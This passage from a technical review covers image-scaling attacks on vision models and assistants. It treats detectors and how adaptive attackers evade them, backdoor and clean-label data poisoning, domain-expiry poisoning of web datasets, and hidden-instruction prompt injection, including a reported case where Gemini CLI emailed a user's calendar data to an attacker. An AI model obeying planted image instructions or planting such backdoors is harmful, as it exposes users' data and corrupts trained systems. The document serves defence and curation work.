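Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested all these methods on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They used seven pixel-skipping resizers from OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, with 585 altered images for each and 585 clean ones. They set the detection thresholds on half of the images, for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and tested the methods on the other half. In one experiment the altered images hid an unrelated picture, and in the other the hidden image matched the cover except for a black box of 225 pixels, which could serve as a backdoor trigger.

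They published accuracies, which are easy to misread. Half the test images were clean, so a detector that never flags anything scores 50%. The share of altered images caught follows from

detection rate = 2 × accuracy − (100% − false-alarm rate)

Peak spectrum's accuracy of 89.8% on small boxes, for example, means it detected about 81% of them. The next table gives detection rates calculated this way.

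| Detector | Whole picture hidden: caught | Small box hidden: caught | False alarms (whole picture / small box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 63% | 0.0% / 1.2% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.8% | 81% | 0.0% / 1.1% |
| Median repair, compare (SSIM) | 99.7% | 1% | 0.05% / 0.6% |
| Colour histogram | 98% | 2% | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| Shrink, enlarge, compare (PSNR) | 98% | 0% | 0.5% / 0.8% |
| Repair, compare used pixels by patch | 94% | 54% | 0.9% / 0.9% |
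| Minimum filter (SSIM) | 72% | 1% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Repair, compare model views by patch | 0% | 53% | 0.1% / 1.7% |
| Colour scattering | 13% | 4% | 0.8% / 0.8% |

Several simple methods catch nearly every whole-picture replacement. One of them is the histogram, which Kim and colleagues had dismissed. The minimum filter, however, did much worse than in their test. An operator should therefore test a detector on the images and resizer it will be used with.

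Most methods miss small changes because they average the difference over the whole image. The box covers 0.45% of the model view, so even turning it from pure white to pure black would raise the mean squared difference by only about 290, far below Kim and colleagues' threshold of 1,715. A typical clean photograph scores 219. Comparing the image patch by patch helps because the box fills a much larger share of one patch. The peak detectors help because even a small cluster of altered pixels follows the grid.

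Detection also depends on the trigger's appearance. Peak spectrum caught about 87% of black circles, which were larger than the box, but only about 59% of boxes with a rainbow pattern, whose mixed colours produce weaker peaks. Thresholds set with one trigger worked equally well on the others, so the operator does not need to know the trigger in advance.

The resizer affects the two approaches in opposite ways. An attacker must change more pixels for bilinear and bicubic resizing than for nearest-neighbour. This strengthens the peaks but leaves more pixels to repair, which makes the patch comparison noisier. For small boxes aimed at TensorFlow, peak spectrum's accuracy rose from 85% with nearest-neighbour to 94% with bicubic, while the best patch method's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%.

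A hidden picture can also be a faint layer over the whole image. When the researchers blended it in at 30% opacity, both peak detectors kept 99.7% accuracy, while the median comparison's accuracy fell to 93.5% and the histogram's to 92.5%.

### When the attacker knows the detector

The peak detectors lose much of their lead against an adaptive attacker. Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested attacks that weakened the waves the peak spectrum detector checks, or added decoy peaks to mislead the peak distance detector. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 585 altered and 293 clean images, on which a detector that flags nothing would be 33% accurate. The detection rates below take this into account.

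With the waves reduced to a fifth of their strength, peak spectrum caught about 45% of whole-picture replacements. The reduction also made the attack worse. The typical difference from the cover image rose from about 17 brightness levels to 32, and the hidden picture's label came up in 84% of cases, down from 100%. For small boxes, peak spectrum caught about 23%, and the backdoor still worked as often as before. The typical difference was only about 5 levels, so a reviewer would see little sign of the change.

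Decoy peaks worked even better. At the weakest setting tested, peak distance caught about 43% of whole-picture replacements and almost none of the small boxes. The model still returned the hidden picture's label in 99% of cases. The files lost some brightness and contrast, with typical differences of 27 levels for whole pictures and 18 for small boxes.

When the attacker removed the checked waves completely, peak spectrum's accuracy fell to 33%. Quiring, Müller and Rieck note that a defender could invert the threshold and score 67%. But the detector scored 33% on that test set by flagging nothing, so inverting it would flag every image, including the clean ones. A separate lower limit that flags unnaturally weak waves might be more useful, though Quiring and colleagues did not test one.

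JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, does less to hide an attack. At a strong setting (quality 50), both peak detectors still scored at least 96% on whole pictures, and the compression ruined most of the attacks, with the hidden label coming up in only 24% of cases. With small triggers, the backdoor still worked in about 74% of cases, and peak spectrum caught about 57% of the boxes.

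The researchers support comparing a file with its enlarged model view by argument, not by an attack experiment. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small image, usually several times, so a hidden picture in the model view must also appear in the enlarged copy. They confirmed this in the code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow. A pixel-by-pixel comparison should then expose the hidden picture unless the attacker makes it resemble the cover, which defeats the purpose of the attack. The histogram method starts from the same enlarged copy but lacks this protection, as Quiring and Rieck had shown.

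The argument does not cover changes to small regions, which the whole-image comparison misses even without an adaptive attacker. Patch comparison might fail against a trigger spread over several patches, and nobody has shown how well it would work in that case. The argument also does not cover the small adversarial changes that Gao and colleagues used the resizer to hide, which got past three detectors.

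Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend combining both approaches. In the ordinary whole-picture test, a majority vote among the four best methods made no errors. But if the vote is among two peak detectors and one repair-based method, an adaptive attacker can win it by getting past both peak detectors. An operator worried about such attackers should investigate a file when any one method flags it, and accept more false alarms. For small boxes, flagging on any of four methods caught 87% with 4.9% false alarms, while a majority vote of the same four caught 73% with none.

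### What a flag is worth among a million images

Detectors make far fewer false alarms than human reviewers, but in a large collection even a low rate adds up. Suppose a collection of one million images contains 100 altered ones, each hiding a whole picture. The first row uses the rates of Kim and colleagues' majority vote, and the second those of the histogram in Quiring and Rieck's test:

| Detector | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
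|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false alarms, 99.8% caught | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% false alarms, 94.5% caught | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A reviewer with the error rates from Kelly and Flanery's quiz would flag about 371,000 clean images. The better detector leaves about 1,100 files to check and the other leaves about 10,100. At 6.5 seconds each, checking the 1,100 files would take roughly two hours. Checking should also be easier than unaided review if the software shows the full-size image and the model view side by side. For a small trigger, the software would need to mark the region where the two versions differ.

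For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 10,000. The published tests are too small to show that any detector is this accurate. Kim and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.1% comes from one false alarm among 1,000 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 5,600 per million. The 2023 test used 293 clean photographs, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 per million. Using seven resizers did not make the sample seven times larger, because they all processed the same clean photographs. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with reasonable confidence, an operator would have to run the detector on about 30,000 known clean images without a false alarm.

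The 2021 version of *Decamouflage* reports an accuracy of 98.5%, which is even less informative because it does not separate false alarms from misses. If half the test images were clean, as in the preprint, and all the errors were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 3%.

Deleting every flagged image without checking it could also distort the collection. False alarms are probably more common for some subjects than others, because photographs with fine regular patterns are more likely to resemble altered ones.

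Computing time is a minor concern. At the speeds Kim and colleagues measured, one desktop computer could compare each of a million images with an enlarged copy of the version the model receives in about three hours, or run the slower minimum filter on all of them in two days.

### Rejecting a file or repairing it

Rejecting a flagged file creates a record of possible tampering and lets a person check the file. If the system instead repairs every file, or averages all its pixels, the model receives something close to the cover image and the operator never learns of the attack. This is true even if one contributor uploads forty altered images. Quiring, Müller and Rieck argue for detection because it lets an operator scan a collection before trusting or publishing it and may help to trace the attacker.

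Detection also suits systems that the operator cannot modify, such as a purchased product with a built-in resizer. The operator can check stored training images once instead of using a slower resizing method each time the images are used, but has to repeat the check if the model's input size or resizer changes.

Kim and colleagues make three objections to repairing altered pixels. Safer resizers may be incompatible with existing systems, traces of the altered pixels can remain after averaging, and repair lowers the quality of every image, including clean ones. The first objection is weaker where the existing library already offers averaging. The third is a real drawback, but rejecting images has a comparable one. The median filter changed the label of about 1% of clean photographs, while a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate rejects 1% of them and leaves the others unchanged. For an identity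 photo, rejection may be worse for the person than a slight blur.

If a detector misses an altered image, the model receives the hidden picture in full. Averaging does not depend on a detection threshold, so it weakens the hidden picture in every file. When a detector rejects an image, the sender also learns that the attempt failed, which helps someone who intends to keep trying.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend using both a detector and a resizing method that averages all of an image's pixels. An operator could run the detector first, store the original file with its score and model view, and then resize every accepted image with the averaging method. Storing the original matters because the resized copy no longer contains the evidence of tampering. The detector would also have to imitate the pixel-skipping resizers that attackers are likely to target, since a model view made by averaging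 would match the file even if someone had altered it.

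## Poisoning experiments: what they mean for checking training data

Detectors and safer resizers help only teams that have thought about resizing. More commonly, a person safeguards training data by checking each picture against its label and rejecting mismatches. This works against simple data poisoning, because a model usually learns wrong answers from mislabelled pictures. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to accept strangers as the administrator could submit strangers' photos labelled "administrator", but a reviewer who knows the administrator's face would reject them.

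An image-scaling attack gets mislabelled photos past a reviewer who checks that each image matches its label. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the attacker adds a trigger to photos of two people, Alice and Bob, and hides each photo inside a picture of the administrator. The reviewer sees the administrator's face with the administrator's name. The model receives the photo of Alice or Bob with the trigger, under the same name, and learns to identify anyone who shows the trigger as the administrator. Comparing images and labels more carefully would not help, because the label fits the picture the reviewer sees.

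Reviewers could see the hidden photo if they looked at the resized images, but they rarely do. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that resizing and training usually run as one pipeline, so a company that labels images inspects the raw files and not the resized ones.

Researchers call poisoning *clean-label* when every label fits what a person sees. Resizing is one way to achieve this, and other attacks add changes too faint for people to interpret. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that simple label checks are not enough against such methods, and *Checkerboard* (2026) presents one whose trigger comes from a formula, so the attacker does not need to train a model first. Attacks that use faint changes belong to the noticing gap, so showing reviewers the model view would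 not expose them.

### Two experiments on a small classifier

Quiring and Rieck combined poisoning with image scaling in 2020. They trained a small network on 40,000 of the enlarged CIFAR-10 thumbnails mentioned earlier, which fall into ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships. TensorFlow's bilinear resizer shrank the images back to 32 by 32 pixels, a scaling ratio of 8.

In the first experiment, the researchers added a black square to the lower-left corner of some training images and changed their labels to a class they had chosen. When they altered 5% of the training data, about 2,000 images, the network assigned that class to almost every test image with the square. Its accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. The researchers then hid the square with an image-scaling attack, first in the test images only and then in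 the training images too. The success rate stayed the same because the network received nearly the same pixels either way.

A careful reviewer might still have caught this attack. The high-contrast square left unusual noise in its corner, though Quiring and Rieck thought this would be hard to notice in a quick audit. The labels were also wrong, and hiding the square does not change the rest of the picture. A ship relabelled as a frog still looks like a ship, so a reviewer making the usual check of label against picture would reject it.

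The second experiment kept the labels right. The goal was to make the network misclassify one particular picture, for example to call a certain dog a cat. The researchers took cat pictures from the training set and blended the dog into each at 30% opacity:

model view = 0.3 × dog + 0.7 × cat

Every picture kept the label "cat". After training, the network tended to label the unaltered dog picture as a cat, and did so more often when the researchers had changed more training images. They repeated the experiment with 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes. A reviewer can see a faint dog in the cat pictures unless image scaling is used to hide it. With scaling, the full-size files showed only slight noise, which the researchers could not make out as a dog even on close inspection, and the success rate fell only slightly. Image scaling hides a weak change spread over the whole picture better than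 it hides a small, sharp one.

The two detectors in the study look for signs of image scaling, and they missed the square entirely. Quiring and Rieck did not test general backdoor detectors, which inspect the trained model or its inputs for signs of a trigger, but noted that these would have to run after the resizing step. In principle, hiding the trigger should make no difference to a detector placed there, since the model learns from the same arrays either way.

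Han and colleagues poisoned some lane-detection models using visible triggers and wrong annotations, and others using image scaling to conceal both. They then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-pruning, which deletes rarely active units from a network and retrains what is left. Fine-pruning failed in both cases, because light pruning left the backdoor working and heavier pruning ruined the model's ordinary performance.

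Quiring and Rieck's experiments used a network that was tiny even by the standards of 2020. The researchers did not use web-scale data or vary how the software cropped the images. They also chose a crude trigger and did not try to reduce the number of altered images, so 5% is a poor guide to the share an attacker would need to alter.

### Twenty photographs out of fourteen thousand

*TransCAB* (2022) describes a backdoor that needed far fewer images. It targeted an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each person or thing in a picture. The researchers wanted the detector to overlook anyone wearing a certain blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. They took photos that included a person in the shirt and edited that person out of a copy of each. They used the edited copy as the cover image and the original as the hidden image. A reviewer saw a street scene in which every visible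 object had a correct box. The model received the same scene with the person in the shirt present but unboxed, and learned to treat the shirt as background.

The researchers altered 20 of 14,041 training images, or 0.14%. When they chose the 20 images carefully, mostly front views spread over different scenes, the resulting detector missed the wearer in 90% to 94% of cases in 16 test videos. Two random selections gave 59% and 94%, so luck mattered a good deal. Performance on ordinary images stayed almost the same. The same 20 images worked nearly as well on a related detector (86%) but poorly on one of a different design (36%).

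Matching the cover to the hidden image also helped the altered images evade the detectors from the previous section. Kim and colleagues' shrink-and-enlarge comparison missed 13 of 34 altered images and wrongly flagged 6 of 34 clean ones. Their minimum filter missed all 34 altered images. As with the small boxes in the earlier tests, the two versions of each picture differed in only one region, where the person had stood.

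The lane-detection experiment is less convincing evidence that reviewers would miss poisoned images. Han and colleagues hid images of left-turn roads inside images of right-turn roads and the reverse, altering under 3% of the training images. When two traffic cones stood beside the road in a set arrangement, the poisoned models' predicted direction was off by 21 to 35 degrees on average, compared with 1 to 4 degrees for clean models. The original frames measure 1,280 by 720 pixels, and the four models shrink them by factors of between 1.6 and 4. At those ratios, the resizers they used read every pixel, which makes it hard to hide one image inside another. Road scenes resemble each other more than most pairs of photographs do, which helps the attacker, but the earlier experiments with people suggest that many reviewers would have noticed something wrong.

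The low ratios may also explain why the cones are still visible after median filtering in the one restored image that Han and colleagues show. At such ratios, the filter has no unused pixels to work from.

### Random crops help, a fixed shrink on arrival does not

Training programs for image classifiers often cut a random rectangle out of each photograph, commonly 8% to 100% of its area, and shrink that rectangle, rather than the whole photograph, to the model's input size. They choose a new rectangle each time the image comes up, so the position and the scaling ratio vary.

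Suppose someone alters an image so that a hidden image appears when it is shrunk from 2,000 to 224 pixels a side. The altered pixels lie 8.9 pixels apart. A square crop with half the area is about 1,414 pixels wide, and the resizer samples it every 6.3 pixels, so it only occasionally lands on altered pixels. With a bilinear resizer, altered pixels make up at most 5% of the original, so about 5% of the model's input comes from the hidden image, as scattered specks. The next time the photograph comes up, with a different crop, the specks fall elsewhere, which leaves the model with no stable picture to learn from.

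This works only if cropping comes before shrinking. Some teams resize every image once, when it arrives, to save storage and load data faster. If that step uses a pixel-skipping resizer and a fixed size, the stored file is the hidden image, and every later crop comes from it. This step is a convenient target for attackers because it treats every file the same way.

*TransCAB* trained its detectors with random flips, colour changes and random scaling, and the backdoor still worked, presumably because these changes came after the fixed shrink. Shrinking each image to a random intermediate size first disrupted the hidden image completely, though the paper gives no success rates. The paper warns against intermediate sizes that are whole-number multiples of the final one, because the hidden image sometimes survives those. Han and colleagues suggest random cropping or rotation before resizing but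 leave it for future work, so the argument for random crops rests more on geometry than on training runs.

*TransCAB* also suggests avoiding the usual input sizes. Switching to another common size gives little protection, because the paper estimates that about 60 altered images, 20 for each of three sizes, would cover the standard settings of one popular detector.

Random cropping is also unsuitable for some tasks, because a model that reads documents needs the whole page and a caption may mention something at the edge of the picture. Even where cropping is suitable, a reviewer cannot see in advance what the model will receive. An averaging resizer at intake avoids both problems, because it removes most of the hidden image before any later step and gives the same result each time.

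### Pictures that change after the review

Reviewing the right pixels does not help if the file changes afterwards. Many image collections are too big or legally awkward to publish as files, so their curators publish a list of web links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put any picture behind the old links.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how vulnerable ten such collections were. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, lists of about 400 million and 750 million images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some addresses had already lapsed. To see whether people still downloaded the images on these lists, the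 researchers bought several expired addresses from each, answered every request with "not found" and logged the traffic. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effects of such a swap. They trained a model that matches pictures with captions on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, and left the captions unchanged. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. With a different set of 1,000 images, a safety filter marked a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of cases. The researchers searched two collections for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none. The closest match was an address whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement.

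Their defence is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes if even one byte does. The curator publishes the hash of each picture along with its link, and the download program discards any file that does not match. Six of the collections now publish such hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added the check as an option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. However, the hashes only protect people whose download program checks them. Two older face collections already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check them. Three large collections released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

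The check discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, most of them probably because a website had compressed or resized its pictures again. A team that enforced the hashes would keep only a third of the collection. A mismatch is also very weak evidence of an attack. If someone had swapped 0.01% of the list, or 330 images, only about one mismatch in 5,500 would be malicious.

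A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it because an attacker can design a picture to match the expected hash. It is especially weak against image-scaling attacks, since the altered image already looks like its cover image.

An exact hash shows only that a file matches the one the curator indexed, so it cannot detect an image that was altered before indexing.

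In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued joint guidance, announced in CISA's *AI Data Security*. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guidance recommends hash checks and regular re-scraping by curators, and cites the $60 figure. Re-scraping keeps the hashes current, but each new download needs a new check because it can bring in pictures that nobody has reviewed.

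### A procedure for curators

These results support a fairly short routine for a team that holds its own copies of the images:

1. **Prepare every image once, on arrival.** Turn it upright, flatten any transparency, convert it to full colour, and shrink it with one resizer that averages every pixel. Store the result at or somewhat above the model's input size. If a later step shrinks it again, the ratio will then be low, and low ratios leave little room to hide a picture.
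2. **Show reviewers the stored result.** Display it next to the original, enlarged by a whole number so that the reviewer's software does not blend the pixels. The label has to fit both pictures.
3. **Record hashes of the original and of the stored result.** The training program should refuse any file whose hash has changed since the review. A team that keeps its own copies loses no data this way, unlike one that downloads from links.
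4. **Run a detector on every original, and have people audit a random sample.** As noted earlier, the detector has to imitate resizers that skip pixels.

The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. If a share p of the images is altered and the check never misses one, the chance that n randomly chosen images include at least one altered image is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of n images has a 95% chance of including at least one altered image when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where p is the fraction of images altered. For small p, this is about 3/p. If 0.1% of the images are altered, the sample has to contain 2,995 images.

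Whether 0.1% is the right share to plan for depends on what is being trained. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested attacks on vision-language models during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised collection). Image triggers that worked poorly with 1% of the data poisoned worked consistently at about 5%. Models that learn from web pictures and captions are far more sensitive. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites 0.01% as enough for an almost perfect attack. The table applies the formula to these shares, using the same 6.5 seconds per image as earlier.

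| Share of images altered | Where the share comes from | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Quiring and Rieck; *BackdoorVLM* | 59 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | The weaker attacks in *BackdoorVLM* | 299 | 32 minutes |
| 0.14% | *TransCAB* | about 2,100 | 4 hours |
| 0.1% | Planning example | 2,995 | 5.4 hours |
| 0.01% | Huang and colleagues | about 30,000 | 54 hours |
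| 0.00025% | Carlini and colleagues | about 1.2 million | 2,200 hours |

Auditing a fine-tuning set takes little time and is worth doing. In a web-scale collection, one person would need more than a working year to find a single altered image.

The assumption that the check never misses is optimistic. If reviewers catch only a share d of the altered images they look at, the sample has to grow to about 3/(p × d). With the 57% that people caught in Kelly and Flanery's quiz, it grows from 2,995 images to about 5,200. With the 9% of people who noticed something unprompted, it grows to about 33,000. Reviewers who see the stored result beside the original should do much better than either group, though nobody appears to have measured how much better.

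A clean audit also doesn't prove that a collection has no altered images. If none of 2,995 audited images is altered, the true share is probably below 0.1%, but a collection of a million images could still contain almost 1,000 altered ones.

Larger collections make this worse if attackers need a fixed number of images rather than a fixed share. Souly, Rando and colleagues found this pattern for text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of four sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 altered items, an auditor has to check about 1.2% of the collection, which is 12,000 items out of a million or 12 million out of a billion. The backdoors in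 these experiments only made the models switch language, produce gibberish or comply with harmful requests, and the result may not carry over to images.

At that scale, most of the checking has to be automatic. Huang and colleagues tested a check that uses a trained model to represent each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. For each point, the software measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and divides it by the same measurement for each of its k nearest neighbours. The average of these ratios is near 1 for ordinary images and higher for isolated ones. Poisoned images were isolated, and the check could clean a collection of about three million images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors, presumably not counting the time to train the model. Detectors designed for ordinary labelled data sometimes failed on the same task.

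The check also found an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions 3M that a popular open model had already learned. The experiments did not include image-scaling attacks, but the check works on what the model receives, so hiding a trigger from reviewers should not hide it from the check.

Knowing who supplied each image makes an audit more efficient only if the curator concentrates on new or unknown sources. Suppose all 20 altered images in a collection like the one in *TransCAB* came from one contributor who supplied 500 images. Checking about 70 of that contributor's images would give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Checking that many from each of the 28 contributors of that size would take roughly as many checks as a random sample of the whole collection. If the curator finds an altered image, they should go through everything else that source has sent, using the stored originals.

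## Tests of deployed image services and AI assistants

Unlike a curator who runs the training pipeline, someone who sends pictures to a commercial image service usually can't choose the resizer or store its output, because the vendor shrinks the pictures on its own servers. Researchers have therefore tested these services from the outside. Early tests hid one animal inside a picture of another, and more recent ones hid written instructions for an AI assistant.

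### Four image-labelling services in 2019

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues tested the labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The companies did not disclose how they shrank images, but the researchers inferred each service's settings within minutes.

Their main test used 935 photographs from the web in 17 categories, none of which showed sheep or animals that look like sheep. They cropped each photograph to 800 by 600 pixels and altered it so that a sheep would appear after shrinking. For all 935 files, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent returned "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident label. Azure's results are harder to score because it returns a caption and a list of tags instead of one label. Azure gave the tag "sheep" a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the files.

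The test covered little variety because all 935 files hid the same picture of a sheep. Xiao and colleagues did not ask people to look at the files. The scaling ratios were only about 2.3 to 3.6, and participants in Quiring and colleagues' study mostly missed hidden pictures only when the ratio exceeded 5. So although the services clearly received the sheep, a fair number of reviewers might have noticed it too.

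The researchers reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes when the paper came out, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment since. The closest later test is Gao and colleagues' attack on a Tencent service in 2022 or earlier, which still benefited from the resizing step. The 2019 figures therefore apply to the services as they were then, and it is unknown whether any of the four is still vulnerable.

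### Hidden instructions for assistants

A labelling service that receives a hidden picture returns a wrong label. A vision-language model can also read text in images, so the hidden picture can be a written instruction. This is a form of prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model processes so that the model follows them as if the user had written them. The damage depends on what the model is connected to.

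In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email, using the default configuration, which approved every use of the connected tools without asking the user. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the assistant followed an instruction that appeared in the shrunken version and emailed the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The program showed no preview, so the user could not see the instruction.

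The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail of Bits believes the problem extends far beyond these products. It published demonstrations without success rates, so readers can't tell from its demonstrations how many attempts an attacker would need. Its abstract for the Black Hat Europe conference later that year again lists the Google products and Genspark, but doesn't indicate whether any vendor had changed its software by then.

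Neither the original post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google or Genspark. Two months before the disclosure, Google (2025) described Gemini's general protections against planted instructions, including a yellow banner that appears when Gemini removes a response for security reasons.

A later change to Gemini CLI is relevant to the same weakness, although Google made it in response to a different report. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program's auto-approve mode did not apply the user's list of permitted tools and ran everything, including shell commands, without confirmation. From version 0.39.1, the mode applies the list. Google warned that some automated workflows might silently fail until their owners updated the list.

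Trail of Bits made three recommendations:

- Don't shrink images at all, and limit the dimensions of uploads instead.
- If the software transforms an image in any way, show the user what the model will receive, even in command-line and programming tools.
- Don't let text inside an image trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

The firm advises against relying on a safer resizer, partly because attacks are not limited to the common methods. This seems too pessimistic for image-scaling attacks that depend on skipped pixels, since area resizing withstood Quiring and colleagues' adaptive tests. The advice is sounder for content that survives averaging.

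Zeeshan and Satti (December 2025) reported in *Chameleon* that one version of their hidden-instruction attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, and another in 91 of 100. The success rate varied between 84% and 93% depending on what the user had asked the model to do.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear to be. The trials tested one model on only 20 images, so many trials must have reused the same image. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt to the model's replies, but neither figure appears in the results tables. The paper also reports an average of 23.4 rounds per success for the first version but only about 12.5 queries per trial, although each round should need at least one query.

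Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but report no test with people. The average distances they report correspond to a typical change of about 18 to 22 brightness levels out of 255. Quiring and colleagues counted two pictures as a strong match only if the typical difference was below about 14 levels. Many of the images may therefore have looked odd.

### How far assistants shrink images in 2026

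The services have changed since these demonstrations. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) checked in November 2026 how seven models from four vendors handle large images. They compared the documented rules with the number of tokens each service reported. Tokens are the units a model processes, and for most of these services each token covers a small square of pixels. The table shows what happens by default to a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels.

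| Service | Default rule | What the model receives | Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5) | At most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | 2,212 × 1,659 | 1.8 |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash) | At most 1,120 tokens | About 2,300 pixels wide (estimate) | 1.7 |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol) | Full size, but rejects very large images | 4,000 × 3,000 | 1 |
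| Qwen3.8-27B, as hosted | Shrinks only above 16,384 tokens | 4,000 × 3,008 | 1 |

At a downscaling ratio below 2, even a bilinear resizer with a fixed kernel uses every pixel, which leaves an attacker little room to hide content. Nearest-neighbour would still skip about two thirds of the pixels at a ratio of 1.8. Vohra and Xu measured how much detail survives but did not identify each service's resizer, so their work can't rule out that some services use nearest-neighbour.

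Larger images and lower-resolution settings raise the downscaling ratio. An 8,000 by 6,000 pixel photograph reaches Claude at a ratio of 3.6, while OpenAI's default setting rejects it. Gemini's lowest setting shrinks the 4,000-pixel photograph to about 1,300 pixels, a ratio of about 3.

The vendor's documented rules also describe only the last step before the model, so they may not account for all of the shrinking. An app may have made its own smaller copy of a picture before sending it. Trail of Bits pointed out that newer models rarely need one fixed size, but that the software around them may still shrink images.

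### Text that appears only at thumbnail size

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published tests of their scale-dependent text on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They made the 300 test images by pairing 30 written instructions with 10 kinds of textured scene, such as foliage or woven fabric. They showed each model every image at full size and as a shrunken copy, and asked each time what text it could see. A separate model read the two answers and judged whether they contained the instruction.

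Success again means that the model missed the instruction at full size but found it in the shrunken copy.

| Size of the shrunken copy | Original pixels per new pixel | Average success | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 58.75% | 54.33% to 62.67% |
| 128 × 128 | 16 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | about 5 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | about 2 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

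Some of this decline follows from the definition of success, which requires a model to miss the text in one picture and find it in the other. This can hardly happen as the copy approaches 512 pixels, because the two pictures become the same. The few successes at 336 pixels may include ordinary variation, where a model overlooks faint text in one answer and mentions it in the next.

The definition also leaves out images that a model can read at both sizes. These may be more useful to an attacker because they do not depend on a particular resizing. The success rate therefore measures how often a model reads an image differently at the two sizes, not how dangerous the images are.

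A 64-pixel copy is far smaller than anything in the previous table. Under the default rules that Vohra and Xu describe, none of the four services should shrink a 512-pixel image. For Claude to receive an image shrunk by a factor of 8 on each side, the original would have to be about 17,700 pixels wide and 13,300 high, and a simple limit on dimensions would reject it. Zhao and colleagues present the 64-pixel setting as a stress test and don't assume that services work this way. The result matters mainly for software that analyses thumbnails or uses very small models.

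### From reading an instruction to acting on it

A model can read a hidden instruction without obeying it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether two web agents, programs in which a model operates web pages on a user's behalf, would obey such instructions. Each agent visited a page that contained ordinary controls, elements belonging to the attacker, and one of the images.

The Gemini 3 Flash agent reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, compared with 37.33% for the study's baseline. GPT-4o did so in 30.33% of runs, compared with 12.67% for the baseline. Both took actions that served the attacker much less often, in 4.00% of runs for Gemini (baseline 2.33%) and 3.67% for GPT-4o (baseline 1.67%).

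These percentages match 300 runs per condition, so Gemini took 12 such actions compared with 7 at baseline, and GPT-4o took 11 compared with 5. Taken separately, either difference could be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that agents notice the text but weak evidence that it changes what they do. Both models are older than those Vohra and Xu tested in the same month, and a newer agent might read the text more reliably or resist it better.

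A rate of 4% is still a problem if an attacker can put images on many pages. If the risk on each page were independent, an agent that saw such images on 50 pages would have an 87% chance of taking at least one action that served the attacker.

### Why averaging leaves the text in place

Zhao and colleagues also tested five ways of processing an image before the model receives it. For this they used a separate set of 100 images and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which succeeded in reading the hidden text in 68 of the 100 shrunken copies and not in the originals. None of the treatments changed that count by more than one image:

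| Treatment | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resizing | 67% |
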